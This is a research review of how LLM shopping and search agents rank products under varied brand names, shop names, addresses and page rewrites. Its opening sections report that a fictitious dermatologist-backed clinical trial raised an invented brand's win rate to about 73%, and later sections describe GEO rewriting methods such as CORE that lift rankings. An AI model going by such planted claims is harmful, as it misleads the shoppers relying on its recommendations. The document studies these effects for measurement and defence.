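Authority claims worked best. The standard version stated that dermatologists had helped develop the product and cited a fictitious peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants that confirmed its effect. With this text, the invented brand won 73.3% of the time, up from about 4% without it. Claims about popularity, such as thousands of positive reviews, raised the win rate to 50.7%. Claims of scarcity, warnings about skin damage and comparisons with more expensive products raised it only to between 9.6% and 12.9%.

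The models again differed in how they responded to authority claims. A product with the standard claim won 99% of trials with Gemini, 69% with GPT-4o-mini and 55% with Claude. A more extravagant version, which cited a Stanford laboratory, a journal article and an award, raised GPT-4o-mini's figure to 92.5% but cut Claude's to 8.8%. Claude may have treated it as less credible. The team regard these patterns as exploratory because they tested only three strengths of claim.

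A real clinical trial would be a good reason to prefer a product, so the experiment shows how readily models accept a seller's unsupported evidence. It doesn't show whether better wording helps when the facts stay the same. In a third experiment, the benefit of making the claim shrank as more of the invented brands made it too.

Chu and Hou value the authority claim at 0.17 rating points. To get this figure, they looked for the rating advantage that would have produced the same 73.3% win rate in their earlier experiment. There, 0.1 stars gave 64.3% and the next step, 0.2 stars, gave 76.7%. Linear interpolation between them gives

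0.1 + 0.1 × (73.3 − 64.3) / (76.7 − 64.3) ≈ 0.17 stars

By the same method, the claim is worth a 15.3% discount or 1.9 times as many reviews.

The conversion to stars is easy to grasp but much less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Allowing for differences between models, products and languages, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 58.9% to 86.7%. The lower end converts to about 0.09 stars. The upper end has no star equivalent, because no rating advantage in the earlier experiment produced a win rate above 76.7%.

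The 0.17-star figure also doesn't describe the individual models well. GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand in 69% of trials with the authority claim, an invented clinical trial, and in 92% with 0.1 more stars, so the claim had less effect on that model than 0.1 stars. Claude chose the invented brand in 55% of trials with the claim, but its response to higher ratings levelled off at 42.5%, so no rating increase in the experiment would match the claim's effect.

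## The same product page published under different brand names

The skincare trials couldn't separate a preference for known brands from a penalty against unknown ones. Monaco and colleagues came closer in the second of their two studies, where they presented the same product page under several real brand names and one invented name. They also used full pages from companies' own websites, so the competing products differed as real products do.

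### Twenty-four questions with five pages each

The questions, all in Italian, come from what people in Italy type into Google. There are six each on insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport. Examples include which treadmill to choose, which retinol is best, and which policy to take out for vet bills.

The team chose brands from 240 answers that generative search engines had already given to each question. A brand qualified if at least five of those answers named it, it had an official website, and it sold the product under its own name. The team set aside the most popular of the most frequently named brands so that they could use its name later. They then took one page from each of the five most frequently named remaining brands and removed menus, customer reviews and related products but kept the rest of the text.

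The names on one of the five pages, the target, change from trial to trial, while the other four pages keep their real names. The team wanted a target that usually ranked near the middle, but its brand also had to have at least twice as many Google searches as the less-known replacement and at most half as many as the better-known one. In four questions, the target's average rank in the preliminary test was outside the range from 2 to 4.

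GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the pages with web search off. The team told each model that the pages were in random order, and asked it to answer the shopper's question and then rank all five. The team ran each of its ten balanced page orders twice, so the position effect cancels out in any comparison between two versions of the target.

Each version of the target also had four texts, the company's original and three rewrites. The total is 24 questions × 5 sets of names × 4 texts × 20 runs × 4 models, or 38,400 rankings.

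### Five sets of names for one text

The team replaced every name on the target page with a placeholder, then filled the placeholders in five ways, which they call signatures. The examples in the table are for the question about running shoes, but the ranks are averages over all 24 questions, where 1 is best. The first and last ranks are published figures, and the middle three are calculated from the published differences.

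| Signature | Running-shoe example | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| True brand, real product name | ASICS, the shoe's real name | 3.21 |
| True brand, invented product name | ASICS, an invented shoe name | 3.35 |
| Better-known brand, invented product name | Nike, the same invented shoe name | 3.41 |
| Less-known brand, invented product name | Mizuno, the same invented shoe name | 3.46 |
| Invented brand, invented product name | Kervino, the same invented shoe name | 3.65 |

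A model that has learned Nike's range may detect a mismatch when a page attributes an unfamiliar shoe to Nike. The team therefore added versions that gave the better-known and less-known brands the names of their own real products, such as the Nike Pegasus 41 or the Mizuno Wave Rider 29. The rest of the page still described the ASICS shoe. This was possible for 15 of the 24 questions. None of the 15 were about travel, because a holiday is often tied to one particular place. Two extra signatures for each of these questions produced another 9,600 rankings.

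### Where the 0.44 positions come from

The page ranks 0.44 positions higher on average under its true brand and product name than under the invented ones (95% interval 0.23 to 0.69). This gain is larger than the 0.27 positions the page gains from appearing first in the prompt instead of last.

The other signatures divide the 0.44 into three steps.

| Change on the target page | Gain in positions | 95% interval |
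|---|---|---|
| Real product name instead of an invented one, under the true brand | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| True brand instead of the less-known brand, both with the invented product name | 0.11 | −0.06 to 0.29 |
| Less-known brand instead of the invented brand, both with the invented product name | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| All three changes together | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.69 |

The steps add up because each one starts from the version where the next one ends, so the ranks in between cancel:

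(3.35 − 3.21) + (3.46 − 3.35) + (3.65 − 3.46) = 3.65 − 3.21 = 0.44

The sizes of the last two steps depend on which real brand is in the middle. If the better-known brand is used instead, the steps are 0.06 and 0.24.

The 0.19 is a familiarity effect, and it may be an underestimate because a model might have enough information about Mizuno to detect that the page doesn't describe a Mizuno shoe, but it can't detect a similar mismatch for Kervino. When the less-known brand carried one of its own products, it beat the invented brand by 0.29 positions (0.14 to 0.46), although this figure also includes the effect of a real product name.

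The 0.11 is harder to interpret because the true brand is more popular than the less-known one but also fits the text better, and a model may still recognise whose page it is. To estimate the effect of a mismatched brand, the team compared the true brand with the average of the two replacements, using the invented product name throughout. The page lost 0.08 positions (−0.02 to 0.20), an interval that also includes zero.

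A few brands account for much of the average gain of 0.44 positions. With the companies' original text, the true brand gained more than 1.3 positions for Montblanc perfume, Allianz Direct car insurance and Veratour holidays. These three questions account for at least 0.16 of the 0.44 positions (3 × 1.3 / 24), so the other 21 average about 0.3. Leaving out any one question keeps the average between 0.39 and 0.49, so no single question is responsible for the result. But a typical brand probably gains less than 0.44, and another set of 24 questions could easily give a noticeably different average.

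### Differences between models and between sectors

The true brand helped the page with all four models and in all four sectors. The table gives the gains in positions.

| | True over invented brand | Real over invented product name | Less-known over invented brand | Better-known over less-known brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| Gemini | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
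| GPT | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Insurance | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Fashion and beauty | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Sport | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Travel | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

DeepSeek's total effect is less than half of GPT's, so the choice of model could matter a lot to a new company. The sector figures are less reliable because each averages only six questions. Monaco and colleagues present the whole breakdown as descriptive and give no intervals for it.

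The sector totals also seem to have different causes. In fashion and beauty, more than half of the effect comes from the product name. Perfumes and serums often have reputations of their own, so a model may have learned about the product as well as the company. In insurance, the product name adds almost nothing, while a less-known real insurer gains 0.32 positions over an invented one. Some of this may be sensible caution, because a customer pays now and depends on the insurer to pay out later. An unknown insurer is therefore a risk even if its policy looks good. This reasoning would be a weaker defense of a preference for familiar running shoe brands.

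### Why the popularity result is weaker than the familiarity result

When the page used the same invented product name, it ranked only 0.05 positions higher under the better-known brand than under the less-known one, and the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that popularity has no effect. An ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but cannot support it, as Halsey (2025) explains to biologists in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. He recommends confidence intervals or equivalence tests instead. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes an equivalence test as a way to check whether any difference that exists is "too small to matter for practical purposes".

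The interval for the popularity effect runs from −0.11 to 0.22 positions. If a tenth of a position is the smallest effect that matters, the experiment can't rule out one that large. On this comparison alone, popularity could matter as much as familiarity, since the upper end exceeds the 0.19 positions that the less-known brand gained over the invented one.

The versions with real products give better evidence. On those 15 questions, the better-known brand's advantage over the less-known one was −0.02 positions (interval −0.16 to 0.11), and the less-known brand's advantage over the invented one was 0.29 (interval 0.14 to 0.46). The intervals don't overlap, so on these questions a less-known brand with a real product gained more over an invented brand than a better-known brand gained over a less-known one. These versions leave out travel, so the difference may not extend to it.

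The replacement brands differed in popularity, which the team measured by how often people in Italy searched for them. On a typical question, the better-known brand drew about 240 times as many searches as the less-known one. The ratio ranged from about 4 for eye creams (Shiseido against Neutrogena) to about 38,000 for cheap perfumes (Zara against Berdoues).

The number of searches for a name may be a poor guide to how strongly a model associates it with a particular product. Zara counts as the better-known brand for men's perfume, although most people who search for Zara are presumably looking for clothes. Renault counts as the better-known brand for car hire, although the page tested belongs to Avis. Italian search numbers can also miss a brand's reputation in other countries. Wilson counts as the less-known brand for padel rackets, but it is a famous tennis brand, and the models learned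 from text written in many countries.

The models rated the better-known brand as better known than the target brand in only 14 of the 24 questions. On those 14, its advantage over the less-known brand rose from 0.05 to 0.15 positions, which was still not significant. The experiment provides clear evidence of a familiarity effect but not of a popularity effect, though a test that chose brands using the models' own ratings might find one. Popular brands did appear more often in the team's audit of live search engines, but those engines had to supply the brand names themselves.

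### The invented brand is not quite a new company

The four competing pages always carried real brand names, so a penalty for unknown names could explain the invented brand's lower rank here too. Two real brands of very different popularity produced similar gains, which fits that explanation. It also fits a preference for all known brands about equally, which would produce the same rankings in an experiment like this.

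With search off, the models also couldn't look Kervino up. A shopping agent with web access would find no trace of the company and might treat that as a warning, which would increase the effect. A real new company would usually have some reviews, shop listings or press coverage, which might reduce the effect. The team also removed customer reviews from the pages, so a new company couldn't show that its customers were happy. The 0.44 positions could therefore be too high or too low for a real newcomer. As a better test, Monaco and colleagues suggest using real brands founded after the models' training ended and leaving search on.

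They also measured the target's rank, not whether an agent bought it. An agent that buys one product chooses only the top-ranked one, and the target usually started near the middle. Moving from an average rank of 3.65 to 3.21 therefore matters more to a shopper who reads a list of recommendations than to one who lets the agent buy whatever comes first.

### Recognising a brand after its names are gone

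To measure residual recognition, the team showed each model the target pages without their names and asked which real brand each page belonged to. Each model answered three times per page, giving 12 answers per page across the models and 288 in total.

The models named the true brand in 38% of these answers. They recognised both pages from the skincare company The Ordinary every time, Trek's electric bike in 92% of answers and Nox's padel racket in 83%. They never recognised four pages, including Allianz Direct's car insurance. Gemini was correct most often (65%) and DeepSeek least often (14%).

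The 38% is an upper limit on how often recognition could have affected the rankings, because a model that correctly guesses the brand when asked may not make the connection when it is only comparing five products. Tests of masked text often invite guesses. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), for example, asks a model to identify a company from an anonymised text and to give its best guess if it is unsure. The Italian team followed the test in *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026), which found that models identified well-known American internet providers from masked profiles more often than chance, but never identified small software vendors.

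Recognition could distort the measured brand effect in either direction. If a model recognises The Ordinary behind an invented name, it may still rank the page higher because of The Ordinary's reputation, which would make the measured effect too small. But the model might also rank a page lower because its name and content don't match, which would make the effect too large. No ranking answer mentioned the original brand when the page carried another name, but recognition could still have affected the rankings.

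If either distortion were strong, the brand effect should differ between pages that the models often recognise and pages that they rarely do. There was little sign of this across the 24 questions, where the rank correlation between recognition and the total effect was only 0.10 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). No model recognised Allianz Direct's page without the names, yet it was one of the three pages that gained most from their true brand. A model can be very familiar with an insurer's name without being able to tell its policy from other insurers' policies.

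With so few questions, though, a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.3 to 0.5, so a strong relationship is unlikely but a moderate one is still possible. Chen and Koudas report a similar result for their own products, where how much a brand gained when its name was revealed did not correlate with whether the models could identify its masked profile.

Restoring the real product name helped more on pages that the models recognised more often. On the 11 pages they recognised in at most a quarter of answers, it gained only 0.03 positions, compared with 0.24 on the other 13. This would make sense if the models recognise a page because they already know the product. The name could then prompt them to use what they learned about the product in training, while an unfamiliar product's name would add little to the information on the page.

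The type of product may explain part of the difference, however. All six fashion and beauty pages are among the 13 that the models recognised more often, and product names mattered most in that sector, at 0.39 positions. The other seven pages in that group gained only about 0.11, calculated from the published averages. The rarely recognised group consists almost entirely of insurance and travel pages, and some insurance and travel pages don't mention a product name, so there was nothing to restore. Recognition may therefore not be the main cause of the gap between 0.03 and 0.24.

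If the total effect is about equal in both groups but the product name contributes more on recognised pages, the brand name must contribute less there. One would expect this if the models partly recognise the real brand on those pages despite the mask, and it still influences their choices. This is a guess, because the team doesn't publish the brand-name effect for each group, but anyone with their data could check it.

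### Rewriting the page without changing its facts

A new company can't quickly make itself known to a model, but it can rewrite its page. Companies now sell this as generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means editing a web page so that AI systems mention it more often or rank it higher. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues introduced the idea in *GEO* (2023) and reported that it could raise a page's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%.

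Monaco and colleagues tested three kinds of rewrite. One put the most important information first and added headings and lists. The other two, which they took from the 2023 work, made the text more fluent or more authoritative. GPT-5.5 wrote all the rewrites from the template before the team filled in any names, so every brand received the same wording. The team kept a rewrite only if it preserved every number, its length was within 15% of the original, and DeepSeek found no added or missing facts.

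The rewrites gained an average of 0.02 positions, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.049. This null result is far more informative than the one on popularity, because the interval rules out an average gain of more than 0.05 positions, about a ninth of what the true brand and product name gained. Rewriting didn't noticeably narrow the gap between the invented brand and the true one, since it gained the invented brand 0.023 positions and the true one 0.016. GPT didn't favour its own writing, as its rewrites worked no better on GPT than on the other three models.

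The result doesn't contradict most of the earlier claims for GEO. The methods that helped most in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments added citations, quotations and statistics, so they changed what a page contained as well as how it read. So did the invented clinical trial that helped unknown skincare brands win in Chu and Hou's experiments. Changes of style alone have been less effective. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar set of rewrites on thousands of real product descriptions and other documents, and found most of the rewrites largely ineffective. Moving a document higher in the list that the model reads helped much more.

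Wording can still matter a lot when the products are otherwise the same. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published web pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six versions of one product, with the same specifications and almost the same price. One version kept the original text, and the other five had rewritten descriptions and reviews. ChatGPT put the version from a method called CORE first for 76% of the brands and the original first for only 2.5%. Each version would come first about 17% of the time if the text made no difference. Gemini and Grok also put CORE's version first for about two thirds of the brands.

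CORE had an advantage over the Italian rewrites because it revises a text repeatedly according to how models rank it, and the final rounds used ChatGPT's rankings. It also had no rule against adding claims, although an automatic check found unsupported numbers in only one of its 80 descriptions. But the gain depended on the model. When Kong and colleagues gave the same texts directly to Claude Sonnet 5.5, it ranked the original first for 45% of the brands and CORE's version first for fewer than 3%.

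The competing pages probably matter as much as the method. The six fictional pages gave a model almost nothing to compare except their wording. The five Italian pages described different companies' products, with different features and terms, so smoother wording was only one of many differences. The brand name was also only one of many, but changing it still moved the page by nearly half a position.

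## The same information attributed to different sellers and sources

Monaco and colleagues took their pages from companies' own websites, where the brand is usually also the seller. In most online shops, the brand and the seller are different. A listing for ASICS shoes may also name the shop, a separate seller within that shop, and a web address. A model can have a prior about each of these, so masking only "ASICS" leaves other names that could influence its choice.

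Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested the shop's name separately in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* by keeping the product the same and changing only the shop that appeared to sell it. They also tested news outlets and academic journals, and some of their broadest conclusions are based on those tests rather than the shop tests.

### Asking about 70 shops, then offering a choice

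The team collected the names of 70 online shops from eight regions, including Amazon, AliExpress, Home Depot and smaller ones such as TriniTrolley. They tested 12 models from six developers, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Microsoft's Phi-4 and several versions of Llama and Qwen. Most were small even by the standards of the time, and all now have successors.

The direct experiment measures the model's stated preferences by having it rank two shop names by quality and reliability. The prompt mentions no product, but instructs the model to consider factors such as prices, shipping, customer support and trustworthiness.

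In the indirect experiment, the model sees two listings with the same product name, price and description but different shops, and chooses the more suitable product. These choices are its revealed preferences. The team used 25 products from Amazon, five each from groceries, electronics, clothing, books and beauty. GPT-5 rewrote the descriptions so that they no longer followed Amazon's style.

Seventy names make 2,415 pairs (70 × 69 / 2). Khan and colleagues say on their poster that they tried all combinations to control for order, but they don't give a total. Showing every pair in both orders would take 4,830 questions per model in the direct experiment. Repeating this for all 25 products would take 120,750 choices per model in the indirect experiment.

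They rank the shops by a simple win rate:

preference percentage = 100 × comparisons the shop won / comparisons the shop took part in

This works because every shop meets every other shop equally often, so none gets an easier set of rivals. The average is always 50%.

### Stated and revealed preferences

The standard deviation of these percentages measures how strongly a model distinguishes between shops. It is 0 if every shop wins half its comparisons. It reaches its maximum, about 29 points for 70 shops, if the model ranks the shops in a strict order and always picks the higher-ranked one, so that the top shop wins 100% of its comparisons and the bottom shop wins 0%.

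| Model | Stated preferences | Revealed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 28.1 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 27.9 | 18.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 11.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 24.3 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen | 21.9 | 3.1 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 20.5 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 28.8 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 16.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 0.0 |

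Most models show clear preferences between shops when asked, but these preferences rarely affect which product they choose. Ministral-8B is the extreme case. It ranks the shops in almost strict order, but when it chooses a listing, each shop wins about half its comparisons. Only Phi-4 and GPT-4.1-Mini show strong preferences in both experiments.

Khan and colleagues also use Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to check whether the two rankings put the shops in the same order. The agreement varied widely between models and between types of source, so how a model rates a shop is a poor guide to what it will choose. Models with strong preferences produced rankings that agreed closely with one another, but few models had strong preferences between shops in the indirect experiment, which left few to compare.

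A model can have a value of 0 in the last column and still prefer one shop, if it has a stronger preference for whichever product comes first. The team set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer instead of sampling. A model that leans slightly towards Amazon but more strongly towards the first product will therefore choose the first product every time. Since each shop comes first in half its comparisons, each will win exactly 50%.

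With no invented shop name for comparison, the experiment also can't separate a preference for Amazon from an unknown-name penalty against obscure shops.

The effect of a shop's name also depends on the product. In one ranking, Best Buy won 97% of its comparisons for electronics but only 51% for groceries. The difference is reasonable, since Best Buy is an electronics retailer and a model might suspect an error if it appeared to sell groceries. But it means an experimenter can't measure a shop's brand effect once and apply it to every product. It may also help explain why stated and revealed preferences differ, because the direct question doesn't mention a product.

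### Web addresses and other substitutes for a name

The team repeated the shop experiments with web addresses instead of names. Across the types of source they tested, many models ranked a source similarly under either label when the two looked alike. Hiding the word "Amazon" therefore achieves little if the page still shows amazon.com. A label that looks different can partly mask the source. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its name, but in only 53% under its social media handle, @apfactcheck. The team warn that fraudsters could exploit this reliance on appearance by imitating a trusted source's name.

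The team also replaced the names of news outlets and journals with credentials, such as the number of followers, the founding year or a citation score. The models didn't always use these consistently, and often treated an outlet "established in year Y" differently from one that was "K years old", although both give the same information. The team didn't try this with shops, but the same method could replace a shop's name with its delivery record or years in business, which would show whether a model responds to the name itself or to facts it associates with the name.

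They hid and swapped source names only for news. Each of 3,855 news events came with three articles, and hiding or exchanging the outlets' names changed which article the models chose. They base their claim that a source can outweigh content on this result. The shop experiment can't support that claim because the two listings always had the same content. A shop's name could decide between equal listings, but the experiment didn't test whether it could outweigh a better product.

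Their other shopping experiment does include better and worse offers. It uses 59,375 records of products on Amazon in France, Germany and the United States, and a model has to choose between the sellers of each product. The sellers keep their names, so the experiment tests on-page signals such as price, delivery time and customer feedback. Most of the sellers are too obscure for a model to recognize, but Amazon itself is sometimes one of them. An obvious next test would be to swap Amazon's name with another seller's. The experimenter would also have to remove the other seller's performance ratings, because Amazon publishes none for itself as a seller.

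### Hiding and swapping sources in live search results

*Source Preference in the Wild*, an October 2026 preprint by Song, Park and colleagues, reports several of the missing tests. The researchers gave 1,500 shopping requests, as well as requests for hotels and academic papers, to 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents searched the live web and selected results to show the user. They could read each result's title, short extract and web address but couldn't open the page or buy anything.

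The team matched results that met the same requirements of a request, as judged by a model that didn't see the sources, and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position. All 12 models chose Walmart's results more often than those of an average source, by between 11 and 25 percentage points. The models differed on eBay, even within one developer's range. GPT-5.4 nano chose eBay's results 18 points less often than average, while GPT-5.6 Luna chose them 23 points more often.

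These figures could still reflect differences between the listings, so the team tested 11 of the models with the web addresses hidden and source names in the text replaced with "the website". Restoring the real information raised the scores of preferred sources by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sources by 5.9, across all three types of request. In nine models, the web address alone produced more than 80% of the change, but the team always restored it first. The names in the text might have produced most of the change if the team had restored them first. The full address can also contain information besides the source, such as words that describe the product.

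A model could still recognise a shop, as well as a brand, after its name has been masked. In one of the published examples, the mask removes eBay's name from a rug listing but leaves the phrase "New with tags" and an item number. Both are familiar features of eBay listings, so a model could use them to identify the site.

The team then showed the models two results at a time and swapped their web addresses while keeping the text the same. On shopping requests, the models chose a result more often when its address belonged to a source they preferred than when it belonged to one they avoided. The difference ranged from 19 points for GPT-5.4 nano to 65 for Llama 4 Maverick, with 27 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 39 for Gemini. The team balanced the text and position, so the displayed source must have caused the difference.

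But many of these comparisons were probably not between rival shops. Among the 20 most common sources in the shopping results, the six that most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram. Someone who wants to buy a rug has good reason to prefer a Walmart page to a YouTube one, even if both extracts describe the same rug.

Song and colleagues have a better test of rival shops, which they used as the starting point for a training experiment. Three small models compared products that met the same requirements, with one attributed to Amazon and the other to eBay, Etsy or AliExpress. Before any further training, the models chose Amazon in 54% to 63% of comparisons, a real but modest preference.

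Llama-3.1-8B was used in all these tests. It showed almost no preference between shops in Khan and colleagues' indirect experiment, chose Amazon over the other three shops 54% to 57% of the time, and chose the preferred source 72% of the time in the address swaps. The swaps included sites that aren't shops, which could explain part of the increase. The model was also told to reason before answering in the swap test, while the answer format in Khan and colleagues' experiment put the choice before the explanation. Reasoning first allows information about a shop from the model's training to affect the choice.

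A source's reputation could also outweigh a better match. The team looked at pairs where one result met exactly one more requirement than the other, and counted cases where the model selected only one of the two. In shopping, when the worse result came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source, the typical model selected the worse one just over 80% of the time. When the sources were reversed, it did so about 1% of the time. Between two neutral sources, the figure was about 20%. Some pairs in the first group must again have compared a shop with social media, where the "better" result may not have been for sale. These were also real listings under their own names, so they may have differed in ways that the requirements didn't cover.

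### Telling a model to ignore the source

Only in the news article experiment did Khan and colleagues tell models not to be swayed by preconceived notions about certain sources. The instruction had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. But in the Amazon seller experiment, the models followed instructions about what to look for. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to judge by price. When asked for fast delivery, it chose the fastest offer 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. It may be easier for a model to give more weight to a fact on the page than to disregard a name it has already read.

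Song and colleagues tried two instructions with shopping results. In one, they told the model that the source's address had "no relation whatsoever to the product's price", and in the other they claimed that the retailer it avoided usually had low prices. In a separate test without either instruction, they added the same suitable price to both listings. The table shows how often five models chose the result from the preferred source, and by how many percentage points each change raised or lowered that rate.

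| Model | No change | Address unrelated to price | Avoided retailer is cheap | Same price on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | −1.1 | −17.1 | −3.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | +1.0 | −12.5 | −7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | −0.6 | −7.4 | −17.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | +1.3 | −22.5 | −2.8 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | −0.1 | −11.8 | −28.3 |

The first instruction had almost no effect, but it only asked the models to stop using the source to guess the price. They could still prefer a shop because they associated it with reliable delivery or genuine products. Neither study tested telling a shopping model to ignore the shop altogether. The second instruction worked better, but it replaced one unsupported belief with another, and every model still chose the preferred source more than half the time.

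Adding the price weakened the preference for particular sellers most in Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu. One published answer suggests why. Neither of two listings for Star Wars clothing gave a price, so the model relied on the seller's name and chose the Walmart listing because Walmart's prices were typically low enough for the buyer's $50 limit. Missing prices explain much less of the preference in Qwen and GPT-5.4 nano, whose choices barely changed when the price was included.

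### What a shop's name can tell a buyer

Changing the brand name on a page leaves the physical product the same, but changing the shop's name can change the offer even if the text stays the same, because the buyer may face a different delivery time, returns policy or risk of a counterfeit. Khan and colleagues invite models to consider shipping and trustworthiness in their direct prompt, and they give no information about either in their indirect listings. A model that chooses the better-known shop at the same price may therefore be making a sensible guess. Song and colleagues found that shopping sources whose results met more of the buyer's requirements also tended to have higher preference scores. The correlation was 0.78 among the 20 most common sources for each model and 0.58 with 30 sources.

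An experimenter could test this guess in the same way as the price, by stating the same delivery date, returns period and guarantee of authenticity in both listings. Any part of the preference that disappeared would have come from the missing facts. What remained would be closer to a preference for the name itself, although it could also reflect reasonable doubt that an unknown shop would keep its promises.

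The simplest way to stop a shop's name from favouring one product over another in a brand test is to keep all the products in one shop, as ABxLab did with OneStopMarket. But the shop's name may still change the size of the brand effect, since an unknown brand might be at less of a disadvantage when a well-known shop sells it. To test this, an experimenter would need four versions of each listing, one for each combination of a real or invented brand name and a real or invented shop name.

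## Brand knowledge that acts while the agent is searching

In almost every masking test so far, the experimenter gave the model a finished list of products. Song and colleagues let their agents search the live web, but masked the sources' names only after the search had returned its results. An agent in ordinary use draws up its own list, and a brand prior can affect which products it includes.

### From a question to a recommendation

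A search-based recommendation has four steps. The model turns the shopper's question into search queries, a search tool retrieves pages, the model selects the pages it will rely on, and it writes an answer that names a few brands. Masking the names on the retrieved pages tests only selecting and answering. By then the prior may already have shaped the list, for example because the model responded to a request for a good washing machine by searching for "best Bosch washing machine". The model may also name a brand from memory that no page mentions. The chance that an answer names a brand is therefore

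P(named) = P(retrieved) × P(named | retrieved) + P(not retrieved) × P(named | not retrieved)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the search finds a known brand in 80% of runs and a new one in 20%. The agent recommends each brand in half of the runs where the search finds it, and never otherwise. A masking test on the retrieved pages would show no brand effect, because both brands have a 50% chance of being recommended once found. Yet the agent would recommend the known brand in 40% of all runs and the new one in 10%.

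Real brands can differ more in how often a search finds them than in how often the agent recommends them once found. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) audited about 37,000 runs, mostly on business software and services. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, category leaders such as Salesforce turned up in 77% of relevant searches and regional brands in 3%, a 26-fold difference. When they turned up, Claude recommended the leaders 40% of the time and the regional brands 13%, a threefold difference.

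Some of the first gap is reasonable, because the team at the company Unusual counted any question in a brand's sector as relevant, and a regional payroll program may not suit a buyer in another country. They also counted a brand as found if its name appeared in the model's own search query, so these figures don't separate the model's contribution from the web's.

### Replaying the searches

Chen and Koudas looked at the search step more closely. Over 90 days in the summer of 2026, they collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about two markets. Of these, 143,249 concern home internet in the United States, where a few large brands dominate. The other 14,850 concern software that helps architecture, engineering and construction firms write proposals, a market with many small vendors.

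They sent the questions through the engines' APIs, the interfaces that other software uses, and tested small models: GPT-5.4 nano for ChatGPT, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for Gemini, and Sonar for Perplexity. The results may not hold for larger models or for the consumer apps.

An answer shows which pages an engine cited, but not which pages it found and left out. To see those, the researchers replayed the 651 home-internet questions 13 times and recorded the search queries. For ChatGPT, they also got the ranked list of pages the search returned. Gemini reports only the sources it used, and they couldn't replay the questions on Perplexity.

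ChatGPT wrote about four queries per question, retrieved 26 pages on average and cited three. All 22,315 pages it cited were on its retrieved lists, so a page with good text had little chance of being cited if the search didn't find it. ChatGPT cited 44% of the pages at the top of the list and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. Among pages of the same website, how often and how high the search returned a page explained 32% of the variation in citations. Features of the page itself, such as its length, headings and match with the questions, explained 2.8%.

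ChatGPT's searches also varied widely between runs. When it answered the same question twice on one day, its queries overlapped by only 2.7% and its cited pages by 15%, so a single replay would be weak evidence of which brands it usually finds.

### What the model knows before it searches

The researchers then turned search off, asked the models which brands and websites they would recommend for each question, and treated the answers as each model's prior for that question. When a brand was in the prior, ChatGPT wrote it into its search queries in 67% of cases, compared with 11% when it wasn't. Overall, 28% of ChatGPT's queries contained a brand that the user hadn't named, compared with 5% of Gemini's.

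The prior was also associated with an advantage after the search. Websites the model had named tended to rank higher in ChatGPT's results, and their odds of being cited were 1.6 times those of other websites at the same rank. They received 47% of all ChatGPT's citations, compared with 25% for websites the model had named for a different question, so the link is partly specific to the question.

Chen and Koudas stress that these are associations. A large internet provider would probably appear both in the model's memory and in its search results even if neither influenced the other. ChatGPT also often searched again for companies it had found in its first results, so some of the brand names in its queries came from the web.

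Branded queries may be less common in other markets. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a paper from the AI-visibility company Aiso Boost, classifies only 2 of 42 ChatGPT search queries as branded. The queries came from just 20 questions, on subjects such as law, technology, travel and beauty. Each query also received only one label, so a query that named a brand could have been labelled "commercial" instead.

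### Brands that no cited page names

In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that wasn't in the question, none of the pages it cited named that brand. The name could have come from memory or from a page that ChatGPT retrieved but didn't cite, since it cited only about three of the 26 pages it retrieved.

Memory probably played some part. Among brands with the same support from cited pages, those in the model's prior had 5.8 times the odds of being mentioned. Reliance on memory may also vary between developers. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) cite their earlier finding that 43% to 52% of recommendations from Anthropic's models had no visible support in the retrieved material, compared with 8% to 29% for OpenAI's.

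Monaco and colleagues found much more support when they checked the sources their engines returned. At least one source named the brand for 95.5% of GPT-5.5's mentions, 97.3% of Perplexity's and 60.9% of Gemini's. They couldn't verify another 24.9% of Gemini's mentions because some pages were unreadable. The difference from Chen and Koudas's 46% could come from the model, the market or the set of sources each team checked.

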